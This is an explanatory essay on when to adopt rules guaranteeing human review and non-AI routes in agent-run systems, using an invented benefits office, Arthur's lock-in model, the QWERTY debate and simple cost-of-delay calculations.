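# When to set rules that keep people included, before one AI architecture becomes entrenched

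## What are human-inclusion rules, and what could become locked in?

A human-inclusion rule is a law, technical standard or piece of infrastructure that guarantees people a usable place in a system run by artificial intelligence (AI). It may guarantee review by a person, a power to halt the system, or a route that does not depend on AI. These rules now matter in practice because companies and public bodies hand whole tasks to AI agents, which are programs that plan and take actions such as buying goods or processing a form, and that often deal with other programs instead of people. Some writers argue that the rules must come soon because one way of building and connecting AI may become so entrenched that everyone else has to adapt to it. If nobody reserved a place for people at the start, they say, adding one will then be very expensive.

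The default frame is the set of interfaces, protocols and assumptions that everyone must adopt to take part. For example, when a bank closes its branches and moves its services to an app, a smartphone becomes part of the default frame of banking, although no law requires anyone to own one. "Default frame" and "human-inclusion rule" are working labels, not established terms.

In the opinion piece *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, Stanger (2026) makes the timing argument as an advocate. She writes that what AI firms build in the next few years is "the system their users’ grandchildren will live ...". This sentence combines several claims, which are easier to separate by looking at a concrete system.

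### A benefits office run by agents

A public agency that pays disability benefits might use AI agents to process claims. A claimant's software agent files her claim, one of the agency's agents checks it against hospital and income records, and another decides. The agents communicate through an agent protocol, a shared format that AI agents use to reach tools, services and one another. The format has messages for submitting a claim, requesting a document, approving and refusing, but none for passing the case to a person.

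Suppose the hospital record is wrong and the agency's agent refuses the claim. Three human-inclusion rules would help. A law could give the claimant a right of appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the refusal. A technical standard could add a message type that requests human review, attaches the file and suspends the decision in the meantime. The agency could keep a staffed office that she can reach without an AI agent, by telephone, by post or at a counter.

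Without the standard and the office, the claimant still has a right of appeal, but her agent has no way to invoke it. If it resubmits the claim, the agency's agent reads the same faulty record and refuses again. If she writes a letter, it goes to an inbox that another agent sorts. Meanwhile, the deadline for appeals passes. Restoring only the office would not be enough, since an official who believed her still could not suspend the decision if the deciding agent accepts no such instruction. Restoring only the message type would let her agent file an appeal, but nobody would be there to review it. A court might eventually order the agency to build what is missing, so the right has some value to future claimants, even though this claimant cannot use it when she needs it.

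The American jurist Roscoe Pound described this gap in 1910 as the difference between law in the books and law in action. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) uses his distinction to argue that even well-developed agent protocols do not close the gap by themselves. A protocol can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who answers for the agent or under what legal authority it acted. The paper promotes its own technical architecture and focuses more on liability than on appeals, but its general point applies here too. It also cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, which pursued welfare recipients for supposed debts, as a case of automated decisions doing harm at scale without adequate legal control. The scheme, which was the subject of a royal commission that reported in 2023, did not use AI agents.

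The benefits office is invented, but the missing message type is closer to reality. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, read the specifications of five agent protocols and found no conditions or mechanisms for routing a decision to a human authority. The five included the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024 to connect agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which connects agents to one another. MCP's elicitation feature lets a tool ask the user for input during a task, but asking for a missing date, for example, is very different from handing over the decision.

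The finding covers only what each specification itself defines. Kang and Diponegoro grant that any of these protocols could carry a request for review as ordinary content, and A2A has a formal mechanism for extensions, though nobody had used it for this. They were also considering companies whose agents make joint decisions, rather than claimants with a grievance. Their work is a preprint, and its first author works at a cloud-services firm. Still, the omission fits what the designers set out to do. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, describes A2A's main goal as letting agents collaborate and delegate tasks without human intervention.

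Writing the missing message is not hard. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which a registry lists people with their skills, availability and contact details. An agent can look someone up and send them a structured request. If the request is of the "permission" type, the agent stops until the person answers "allow" or "deny". An agent sends a request when its confidence in the next step falls below a threshold, when the step is irreversible, or when it is repeating the same steps without progress. The paper demonstrates the protocol in a single simulated case, in which an agent repairing a web service asked an engineer before restarting it.

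But in that design the agent decides when to call a human. A benefits agent that is confident but wrong would not call one unless someone had listed refusals among the actions that need approval. The claimant needs a message that she, or an agent acting for her, can send to call a human.

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe an oversight layer, which combines a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs outside intervention with an interface for intervening. They note that another automated system might do the intervening, and that people tend to ignore warnings that come too often. An agency could therefore install an oversight layer to provide "review" and still include no one. The definition above asks for a *usable* place for this reason, and a reviewer without time, information or authority does not provide one.

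In the same paper, Chan and colleagues propose separate digital channels for agents, so that a service could shut the agent channel during an attack and leave the human one open. Like the staffed office, this would protect a route that does not depend on AI. They also consider tighter rate limits on human channels to push agents onto their own, but if done carelessly, this would slow the human route for people too.

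### Four things that "a dominant AI architecture" can mean

Writers who warn about a dominant AI architecture mean different things by it: a model design; a supply of chips, cloud services and models; a family of agent protocols; or an AI system that enforces institutions. Each could set the default frame in a different way.

A model design is the internal plan by which an AI system turns inputs into outputs. If toolmakers, auditors and public agencies all build around one design, they all have to work within its limitations. Suppose the dominant design produces good decisions but no reliable record of its reasons. Agencies would then build appeal procedures that don't rely on such a record, and a human reviewer in a benefits office would receive a decision and a plausible summary, but no record to check them against.

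Dominance in supply means that one company or country provides the chips, cloud computing and models that others depend on. Stanger points out that the leading AI firms train the models, own the infrastructure they run on and revise the terms of use on their own, and that users cannot take the context they have built up with one system to a rival. Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, adds that whoever controls AI controls how it frames questions, which answers it surfaces and which values its defaults contain. An agency that rents an AI agent from such a supplier to make its decisions may find that the agent can only "approve" or "refuse", and that the supplier will not add a third option for a small customer. Both articles are polemics, and Stanger's claim that users have "no exit" is too strong, since Komaitis acknowledges that open-source and locally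 run models give people more control, though he regards them as exceptions.

Protocols shape procedures less visibly. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) observes that nobody is obliged to use such a protocol; it succeeds because each adopter benefits when others use it too. Whoever writes the specification therefore has considerable power over everyone who uses it, even without formal authority. MCP already supports more than 170,000 tools. A benefits agency that wants answers from hospitals' agents has to use the format those agents use, and the procedure will probably lack any step that the format omits. The paper is about security and who controls the protocols, so its evidence applies to human inclusion only by analogy, though a close one.

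The remaining meaning is hypothetical. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a ruling power that trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) to enforce a fixed constitution and gives it the means to do so. An AGI is an AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. The default frame would then be the legal order itself, and no official could grant an appeal to a person unless the constitution provided for one.

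These layers can change independently. OpenAI, Google and Amazon compete but all back MCP, so the market for models can be competitive even when it relies on a single protocol. A rule can also address the wrong layer. For example, a right to move one's data between suppliers would ease the problem Stanger describes but would not change the benefits protocol.

### Two meanings of lock-in

"Lock-in" is also ambiguous, and its ambiguity does more harm. It differs from path dependence, which means that an outcome depends on the order of earlier events and not only on present merits. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) sensibly uses path dependence to explain how history channels a development in one direction, and lock-in to name the processes that make an established choice hard to reverse.

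In economics, difficulty of reversal means cost. A user leaves system A for system B only if

*v*(B) − *v*(A) > *s*

where *v* is the value of each system to that user and *s* is the switching cost, what the user loses by moving. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a note on the typewriter keyboard, divides switching costs into the expense of obtaining and learning something new and the loss that comes from leaving a network of other users. The network part is the awkward one, because no single user can reduce it. As Chan and colleagues say of agent protocols, moving away from a common protocol may mean losing important traffic, and the benefits of the move may arrive only once enough others have moved as well. The classic statement is Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, who showed with a formal model that chance events can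 lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies do not easily undo the result.

Writing on AGI uses the word "lock-in" differently. Forethought adopts a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society locks in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how the feature will turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. For example, there might be five possible long-run arrangements for appeals against official decisions, each with a probability of 20 per cent. If an event raises the probability of one of them to 95 per cent, that is a lock-in under this definition, however easy or hard it would be to change course.

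Forethought chose this unusual definition of lock-in because a test based on whether a society could leave its current state would miss some of the most important cases, those in which the people in power could change society at any moment but never will. The definition is vague, since it doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a fall counts. Forethought also concedes that lock-in in this sense is just a large amount of predictable path dependence.

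Either sense of lock-in can apply without the other. Adding a review message to the benefits protocol might require every hospital and agency in the country to update its software at once, which is a high exit cost, even though nobody knows what benefits systems will look like in fifty years. A regime might also be able to restore human appeals by changing one setting, yet be certain never to do so. Evidence about old technologies mostly concerns exit costs, and little of it bears on the very long run. Stanger's article moves from one sense to the other without distinguishing them. Context that users cannot take to a rival is an exit cost, but the claim that their grandchildren will live inside the same system is a long-range forecast and needs its own support.

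### The argument for acting early

The case for haste can now be set out in five premises.

1. One AI architecture will dominate.
2. Its dominance will be hard to reverse.
3. Human-inclusion rules set before then will shape it.
4. People know enough now to write those rules.
5. The rules will survive long enough to matter.

If all five premises hold, there is a window in which a rule can still change the outcome while imposing a burden society would accept, and it makes sense to use it. The premises must all hold for the same layer and the same sense of lock-in. Someone who gave each a probability of 80 per cent, supposing the ones before it to be true, would give the whole argument a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. A rule that imposes little burden may still be worth adopting on a one-in-three chance, but confidence in one premise is not a reason to accept the others. The argument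 is also only about timing. A right of appeal to a person might be well worth having even if a dozen architectures were competing, but there would be no need to hurry to establish it.

The timing argument assumes that one AI architecture will become entrenched, but that is uncertain. *The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (2026) warns that proprietary protocols could dominate too early and hard-code their constraints into the world's intelligent infrastructure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists nearly the opposite worry, that agent providers may not converge on common standards. Fragmentation would also cause problems for claimants, but not the ones the timing argument describes.

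Komaitis treats the internet as a mixed precedent for whether early choices shape what follows. He argues that its open protocols have lasted and still serve as an escape hatch, even though a few large platforms captured much of what people built on them.

The premise about knowledge draws the most direct objections. *Position* (2025), which argues for interoperability between agent systems, responds to two of them. The first is that it is too soon to worry because natural selection will settle on the best standards. The paper counters with the example of messaging apps, where dominant platforms emerged and left users in closed systems. The second is that early standards slow progress. The paper largely accepts this, so it recommends only minimal standards that others can extend later. A message type that requests human review might qualify, but a detailed code for how a reviewer must weigh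 an AI system's reasoning probably would not.

As for survival, Stanger recalls the Oversight Board that Facebook set up in 2020 to rule on its content decisions, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg dropped fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting the board, which still existed. A statute would be harder to bypass than a body the company created for itself, although the benefits office shows how a statute can stay in force but stop working.

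Some of the premises also conflict. Whatever makes an architecture hard to reverse will tend to protect a rule built into it, even if the drafters got the rule wrong. For example, a standard that sent every refused claim to a reviewer with ninety seconds per file would be about as hard to remove as a good one.

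## How does one technology shut out its rivals?

The argument for acting early assumes that one AI architecture will dominate. The usual economic reason for expecting this is increasing returns, which means that an option becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. A small lead can then grow until nobody chooses anything else. Many goods have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as a country builds more of it, because engineers use the best dam sites first. When returns diminish, the leading option becomes less attractive as it grows, so its rivals keep a share of the market.

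### Where increasing returns come from

Network effects are the most familiar way one technology shuts out its rivals. They arise when each user of a system benefits from others using it too, as with the agent protocols in the previous section.

Learning by use can produce the same pattern even among people who never deal with one another. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once engineers had experience of real flights. Learning also makes it hard to judge afterwards whether the better technology won, because engineers keep improving the winner and stop working on the loser. Arthur suspects this happened to the steam car. Petrol cars pulled ahead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than steam cars. In 1970 a NASA study concluded that a steam engine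 for cars could weigh about as much as a conventional one and cost no more to fuel. But this was only a design on paper, and Arthur advises caution about such claims.

Scale lowers costs. A railway that carries more freight can move each ton more cheaply, which attracts more freight. Makers of complementary products, such as training courses, spare parts and software, also favor the leading technology because they want the largest market. Switching costs keep existing users from leaving rather than attracting new ones, so a technology that gains a lead rarely sees it shrink.

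A remedy for one of these sources may do nothing about the others. Making two protocols compatible weakens the network effect, for example, but the larger supplier still has lower costs.

### Arthur's model, step by step

In Arthur's model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete machine. People arrive one at a time, as their old machines break down, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half are type R, who prefer A, and half are type S, who prefer B. They arrive in random order. In the illustrative numbers below, *n*(A) and *n*(B) are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B.

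| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | 10 + 0.1 × *n*(A) | 8 + 0.1 × *n*(B) |
| Type S | 8 + 0.1 × *n*(A) | 10 + 0.1 × *n*(B) |

At first everyone takes their favourite. Each R moves A's lead up by one and each S moves it down by one, so the lead follows a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets one chip on each toss of a fair coin.

Suppose A happens to get 20 adopters ahead. Those extra adopters add 2 to A's value, which exactly cancels an S person's preference for B. If ties go to the leader, the next S chooses A, and so does the next R. The lead keeps growing, and B never gets another adopter. A lead of 20 for B shuts out A in the same way.

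The race ends when either technology leads by 20 adopters, which takes 400 adopters on average. This is because the average squared lead after *n* fair coin tosses is *n*, and the squared lead is 400 when the race ends. About half of all races end within roughly 300 adopters, but about 6 per cent are still open after 1,000.

If A wins the race after exactly 400 adopters, A has 210 of them and B has 190. Anyone looking only at market shares would think both were still competitive, although B had already lost.

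An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take over, but not which one. That depends on the order in which people choose, which Arthur counts among the "small events". By this he means events the observer doesn't know about, which need not be trivial. Early events change the odds. An initial lead of one adopter gives A a 52.5 per cent chance of winning, and a lead of ten gives it 75 per cent.

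The winner need not be the better option either, though the better option is more likely to win. With the numbers in the table, neither technology is better overall. But suppose type S values B at 12 instead of 10, so that the average person would be better off if everyone used B. Then A needs a lead of 40 to win over the S types, while B still needs only 20 to win over the R types. B wins two-thirds of the races, and A, the worse option, wins the rest.

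Lock-in also becomes harder to reverse over time. In the original example, when A's lead has just reached 20, a tiny subsidy for B would bring the S types back. After another 100 people have chosen A, the subsidy would have to exceed 10 per person, which is as much as B was worth to its own supporters at the start. Arthur concludes that the timing of policy is all-important under increasing returns but matters little under diminishing returns, though a later intervention draws on better information.

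For simplicity, the model assumes that nobody owns either technology or sets its price, and that buyers do not care what later buyers will do. The last assumption fits learning by use better than it fits networks, where buyers have to guess which system others will join. Arthur reports in his 1989 article that rational expectations about later choices can make lock-in more likely, since people who expect A to win have a reason to choose it now.

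### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a patent on a typewriter in 1867. Its typebars struck the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see, so after a jam she might type a string of identical letters before noticing. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. Their changes put all the letters of TYPE WRITER in the top row, where a salesman could quickly type the name to impress customers.

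At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Other inventors were already building typewriters that had no typebars to jam. Two of these, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the middle of the 1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it, to reduce jamming, was disappearing.

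David attributes this to touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and which its inventors had adapted to Remington's QWERTY keyboard. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, so each additional QWERTY office encouraged more of them to learn QWERTY. Having more QWERTY typists made a QWERTY office cheaper to run, which led more offices to choose QWERTY machines. Retraining a typist was expensive, but by then manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, so they adapted to the typists.

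Besides explaining how the layout became standard, David wrote that competition had driven the industry into the "wrong system". His evidence was a keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented in 1932. He wrote that its devotees held most of the world's speed-typing records, and that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of their return to full-time work.

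### The attack on the evidence

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, reexamined the typing studies and found "virtually no evidence" that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (Lewin 2001), a sympathetic review of their work, describes the studies in detail. Dvorak's 1936 book compared groups of students who differed in age and ability, and it had no control group. The 1944 Navy study also had methodological faults, and Dvorak, who owned the patent, was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. Lewin reports a strong suspicion that he helped to run the study, and Liebowitz and Margolis later stated that he supervised it. In 1956 Earle Strong ran an apparently more careful experiment for the US General Services Administration. He concluded that retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than giving them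 more training on QWERTY and would never repay its cost. Later ergonomic studies found no clear advantage for Dvorak.

According to a popular article, Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*, Dvorak's supporters accuse the two economists of distorting the facts in their turn and leaving out relevant information about Strong. But the studies in Dvorak's favour are too weak to support David's claim that the market chose wrongly.

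David's ten-day figure also fits badly with his argument that employers rarely pay for skills their staff can take elsewhere. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would profit even from a typist who left after three months, and the switching cost would be too small to keep anyone on QWERTY. Switching costs could explain why QWERTY survived if retraining took years to pay off, but keeping it would then make sense for people who already knew it.

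### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to the theory. Their *Path Dependence* (1998) divides path dependence into three degrees, according to whether past events caused harm and whether anyone could have avoided that harm. The invented benefits office from the previous section can illustrate each degree.

- **First degree.** The agency picks one of two equally good message formats and sticks with it. History determined the choice, but nobody is worse off.
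- **Second degree.** The agency picks the format that looks best at the time and later discovers that it handles appeals badly. Officials regret the choice, but they could not have known, and changing the format now would cost more than it is worth.
- **Third degree.** A better format is available, people know or could know that it is better, and adopting it would be worth the full cost of doing so, yet the agency does not adopt it. This is a remediable error. It also counts if the chance to correct the error existed only in the past.

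Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only a remediable error shows that the market failed, and they think such errors are rare because somebody can usually profit from correcting them. They criticize a table in Arthur's 1989 article, in which technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards, although with 100 previous adopters B would be worth 34 and A only 20. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could offer early adopters a discount and recover the money later, and that buyers who expected a hundred others to follow would choose B even without a discount. They add that this kind of lock-in occurs only if the option that starts out worse improves faster, whereas network effects would probably benefit both rivals about equally.

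The point about rates of improvement does not affect the example with types R and S, where both technologies improve at the same rate and the worse one still wins a third of the time. The arguments about owners and foresight are stronger, but they also have limits. The developer of a free, open protocol may have no later revenue to make up for an early discount. Foresight helps only if buyers expect others to choose the better option, and as Arthur points out, expectations can also reinforce a lead.

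Liebowitz and Margolis are more optimistic about markets than about law and government, where the people who would gain from a better arrangement often have no way to pay for it. The disability claimant is in this position. She did not choose the agency's protocol, cannot take her claim to a competing agency and cannot pay the hospitals to update their software. A protocol could therefore be efficient for every organisation that adopted it and still be bad for her.

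### David's reply

David answered the theoretical criticism but mostly refused to argue about typing speeds. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, calls the attention paid to the keyboard excessive and describes the story as an illustration of a general process. His 1985 article did say that the story could not establish how much of the world works this way. But as Lewin points out, it also opened by promising a true story, and the claim about the "wrong system" was a claim of fact.

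David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, is more convincing when he separates path dependence from inefficiency. Drivers in one country may keep to the left and drivers in another to the right because of some forgotten accident, and both arrangements may work equally well. He uses "lock-in" for any stable state, good or bad, that a system cannot leave without some outside force or shock. He also thinks the definition of third-degree path dependence almost guarantees that it will be rare, because if everyone involved could gain from a change even after paying all the costs of organising it, rational people would already have made it.

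A government may be able to correct an outcome that private bargaining cannot, and David complains that his critics ignore this difference. He also objects to counting only the cost of the present arrangement, because a bad choice may look tolerable only after people have spent years and money patching it. His example is the "millennium bug", the two-digit years in old software that threatened to cause failures in 2000. He put the likely cost of repairs at $300 billion, which a comparison of the repaired software with an ideal system would leave out.

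The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. David argues that once someone has shown that network effects or learning drive a market, economic theory gives no reason to presume that the best option won, so anyone who says it did must prove it. This is a fair answer to economists who treat survival in the market as proof of quality, but it helps legislators less, because they need evidence that a particular arrangement is bad before imposing costs to change it.

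Lock-in remains a real possibility after this exchange, and Arthur's result does not depend on the keyboard example. But his model shows only that a worse option can win, not that one has won in a given market, and widespread use does not show that a technology is hard to leave. Inferiority and irreversibility each need their own evidence. Agent protocols lack a message for requesting human review, which is some evidence that they are inferior from a claimant's point of view. It is not evidence of irreversibility, since the developers could still add the message.

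### When rivals survive

Arthur's model also helps identify markets that are unlikely to lock in, such as those where returns level off. Suppose the bonus from earlier adopters in the original example could never exceed 1.5 for either technology. No lead could then overcome a preference worth 2, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. If the bonus stopped at 5, one of them could still win through early luck, but once each had more than 30 adopters, neither could shut out the other. An AI supplier whose costs stop falling beyond a certain size would leave similar room for competitors.

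Strong differences in taste slow lock-in. If each type of adopter preferred its favourite by 10 instead of 2, the decisive lead would rise from 20 to 100, and the average wait from 400 adopters to 10,000. A market of only 2,000 buyers would then avoid lock-in about 95 per cent of the time. Arthur mentions two cotton-spinning machines, the ring and the mule, that shared the market until the 1920s. Manufacturers had access to different cotton, and the ring worked well with a narrow range of grades, while the mule was less efficient but could handle more of them. The market for video recorders also divided. VHS won over home users, who wanted long recording times, but broadcasters standardised on Beta because it was better for editing. Liebowitz and Margolis note that the two groups rarely exchanged tapes, so they had little to gain from a common format.

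Network effects are weaker when users can convert between systems cheaply. Engineers can often build a gateway, a device or protocol that lets incompatible systems work together. If a gateway gave users of each technology 80 per cent of the benefit of the other's network, the decisive lead in the example would again be 100 instead of 20. A perfect gateway would remove the advantage of a larger network.

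However, it matters who can convert from one technology to another. Typewriter manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, and they changed them to suit the typists, which helped QWERTY spread. By 1985 the Apple IIc computer had a built-in switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, so converting the machine cost nothing. Users would still have had to relearn how to type, and David doubted that many would use the switch.

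A new generation of technology can also end a lock-in. David describes how microwave transmission, which arrived in the 1950s, undermined the regulatory regime for American telecommunications and eventually led to the break-up of the telephone company AT&T. He adds that such shocks do not come continuously, so an arrangement that eventually fell may still have done harm while it lasted.

A newcomer that starts with no users is at a large disadvantage. If 1,000 people have already chosen A, A is worth 110 to the next R type, eleven times its value when it had no users. Newcomers therefore often keep the old interface to inherit its users, which can carry a lock-in from one generation to the next. Computers have no typebars, but their makers kept the QWERTY layout because people already knew it. A new model design could likewise replace today's AI models while leaving the agent protocols around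 them unchanged.

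## Is it better to act early or to wait for evidence?

Arthur's model supports early intervention, because changing course is much easier before one technology has pulled ahead. But early on, nobody knows which technology will turn out better or what harm it will do. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and writers now call it the Collingridge dilemma. Society knows too little about a new technology's effects to justify changing it while change is easy, and by the time the effects are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

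### Too little knowledge, then too little power

Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners could see the dust, and engineers could reduce it. Nobody could then have predicted the larger effects of mass car ownership confidently enough to justify restricting cars.

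People who build technologies can be just as short-sighted. David writes that Remington's engineers never imagined manuals for touch typing, and that neither side in the contest between VHS and Beta expected films on tape and rental shops to matter. In his view, they made sensible decisions about their own products but failed to foresee what other people would build around them. An early regulator of AI agents has the same difficulty. The claimant in the invented benefits office gets stuck because of how hospitals, agencies and software suppliers connected their systems, and a regulator could not have learned that by examining an AI model on its own.

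In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the American political theorist Langdon Winner claimed that people have by far the widest choice when they first introduce a technique, and lose power over it as equipment, investment and habit build up around it. He compared such choices to laws that found a political order, much as Stanger now compares the AI stack to a constitution. But the same essay includes a case that qualifies his claim. American buses, buildings and pavements shut out many disabled people, mostly through neglect, and builders began to redesign them after disabled people organised in the 1970s. Change was still possible after the original freedom had gone, though it cost money.

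Paul David considered the two problems together for technologies with network effects. He named three difficulties in the title of a 1986 working paper, *Narrow Windows, Blind Giants, and Angry Orphans*, and returned to them in *Some new standards for the economics of standardization in the information age* (1987). Narrow windows are brief periods in which a public body can redirect a network at moderate cost. Blind giants are the public bodies, which have the most influence when they know least about how to use it. Angry orphans are people who invested in a system that lost.

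*Invisible Hands Versus Invisible Advisors* (Greenstein, 1994) helps explain why the windows for setting rules are short. Potential users often hold back while a network is small because they don't want to make an expensive commitment before they know which standard will win. Once enough others have joined, they may all commit very quickly. A regulator who watches the slow early period could easily conclude that there is plenty of time to act.

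Greenstein also draws on the economist Joseph Farrell to explain what happens to orphans, the users who stay with a technology as others leave it. Someone who keeps an old computer operating system loses out as other users leave, whereas someone who keeps an old mousetrap loses nothing when the neighbours buy a better one. A human-inclusion rule can create orphans whether it comes early or late. If an early law makes agencies adopt one message format for requesting human review, and the dominant protocol later uses another, the agencies that complied first have to pay twice. If the law comes late, the orphans are the agencies that have already bought systems without any such message.

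There is also a political argument for acting early. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose standards against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They thought 2021 was a good time to start because few powerful actors yet had a stake in the rules for what AI systems may assert, and they expected opposition to grow as such systems spread.

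This is plausible, but it leaves out a rule's potential supporters. Until an AI system has wrongly refused someone benefits, no wronged claimants exist to campaign for a right of appeal, and a scandal may create such a group. Evans and colleagues would rather have people think carefully in advance than write standards in reaction to a controversy. That is reasonable, but even a good proposal needs supporters to become law. They also warn that overregulation is slow to remove, partly because established firms may lobby to keep rules that make it hard for newcomers to enter. An early rule can therefore gain powerful defenders whether or not it works.

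### The price of delay

Arthur's model gives one way to measure what delay costs. In the example from the previous section, type S people value B at 2 more than A, but each adopter by which A leads adds 0.1 to A's advantage. If A leads by *L* adopters, the subsidy that would bring the next type S person back to B is

0.1 × *L* − 2

This moves only one person. To shrink the lead steadily, a government would also have to subsidize the type R people, who prefer A and need 0.1 × *L* + 2. Half the arrivals are of each type, so the average payment is 0.1 × *L*, and each person who accepts a subsidy reduces the lead by one.

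| A's lead | Subsidy for the next type S person | Expected total cost of cutting the lead to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 8 | about 480 |
| 1,000 | 98 | about 50,000 |

The total grows roughly with the square of the lead, so undoing a lead ten times as large costs about a hundred times as much. Even then, the government would only have reopened the contest, and B might still lose.

In this example, waiting does no harm until the lead reaches 20, after which the harm grows with every new adopter. A government that knew the exact lead would have no reason to act sooner, but one with only a rough estimate of adoption might not notice when the lead reached 20.

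However, these are the costs of moving people from A to B, and a human-inclusion rule would usually leave them on A and change A itself. Such a retrofit, which adds a requirement to a system already in use, might be much cheaper. If every organisation has to update its own software, the total cost grows with the number of organisations, but not with its square. If one supplier can update everyone's software at once, the total may hardly grow at all. Greenstein raised this general problem in 1994, when he complained that economists' concept of irreversibility was too strict and asked whether some features of a standard are easier to change than others.

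### When waiting is worth the risk

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the harm from a needless rule with the harm from a late one.

Suppose introducing a human-inclusion rule causes a loss of 1. If people don't need the rule, it causes a further loss of 2, for instance through delays and pointless paperwork. If people need it and the government misses the chance to introduce it, the loss is 20. The probability that people need the rule is 0.4. The government can introduce it now or wait for evidence that will show whether people need it.

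Acting now costs 1 for certain, plus a 0.6 chance of wasting 2:

1 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.2

Waiting costs nothing if people turn out not to need the rule. If they do need it, the government pays 1 if the window is still open and loses 20 if it has closed. Let *q* be the chance that the window closes before the evidence arrives. The expected cost of waiting is then

0.4 × [(1 − *q*) × 1 + *q* × 20] = 0.4 × (1 + 19*q*)

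This exceeds 2.2 when *q* is greater than about 0.24. Acting early is therefore better if the chance of losing the opportunity is at least one in four, and waiting is better if it is one in five.

The threshold moves a long way when the other numbers change:

| Change to the example | Acting early is better when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.24 |
| The chance that people need the rule is 0.2 | 0.63 |
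| The chance that people need the rule is 0.7 | 0.07 |
| Missing the window costs 10 | 0.50 |
| Missing the window costs 5 | waiting is always better |
| An early rule has a 20 per cent chance of failing, with no second attempt | 0.45 |
| If people need the rule, they suffer harm worth 2 during the wait | 0.13 |
| The rule costs 0.2, and wastes 0.2 more if people don't need it | 0.03 |

The last row matters most for a modest technical standard. Adding an optional message to a protocol could be worth doing early even if it could probably still be done years later.

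Economists disagree about how high *q* is likely to be. Spulber, a critic of antitrust policy based on lock-in, thinks technological lock-in is rare because firms have reasons to connect their systems when doing so is efficient. If his view implies a *q* of 0.05, waiting costs only 0.78 in the original example, about a third of the cost of acting now. He accepts that network effects may exist in information and communications technology, which includes agent protocols, but thinks those industries have found ways to make their systems work together. Even if he is right, his argument is better evidence against a monopoly in agent protocols than against a common failure to include people.

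A government can also lower *q* by getting evidence sooner or keeping the window open longer. If *q* is 0.4, the government should act now, at a cost of 2.2. If a monitoring programme could reduce *q* to 0.2, waiting would cost 1.92, so the programme would be worth up to 0.28.

David thinks the main task of public policy is often to improve the information people use to make choices, and that better information is worth more when commitments are harder to reverse. He also wants governments to try to keep options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers want. He rejects the idea that people who believe in path dependence must want the state to pick winners. But he accepts that waiting disadvantages people today, and that the right time to stop waiting depends on how fast new information is arriving.

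Postponing technical standards to encourage more research can also slow the use of technologies that depend on compatibility, as David points out in *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*. Meanwhile, the market can still settle on its own standard, which people may later find was a poor one. If regulators set no rules on human review while companies converge on a protocol without it, the delay will have contributed to that outcome.

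### What the formal models recommend

In *Standards battles and public policy*, Cabral and Kretschmer add a policymaker to Arthur's model. Two standards compete, and one is better in the sense that more people prefer it, but the policymaker doesn't know which one. She can intervene once, by steering the next few adopters towards either standard.

A policymaker's best choice depends on how far ahead she looks. If she is very impatient and cares only about current users, she should support the larger network at once if its lead is large enough, because each person who joins it benefits more existing users than a person who joins the smaller one.

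A very patient policymaker, who cares only about future users, should do the opposite and support the standard that is behind. The leader is probably better, since more people have chosen it, but it might be ahead by luck. Keeping the race open allows more time for it to become clear which standard is better. Cabral and Kretschmer prove that the best intervention is to cut the lead in half, so if A leads by 10, the policymaker should steer the next 5 people to B. If A is better, it will most likely still win.

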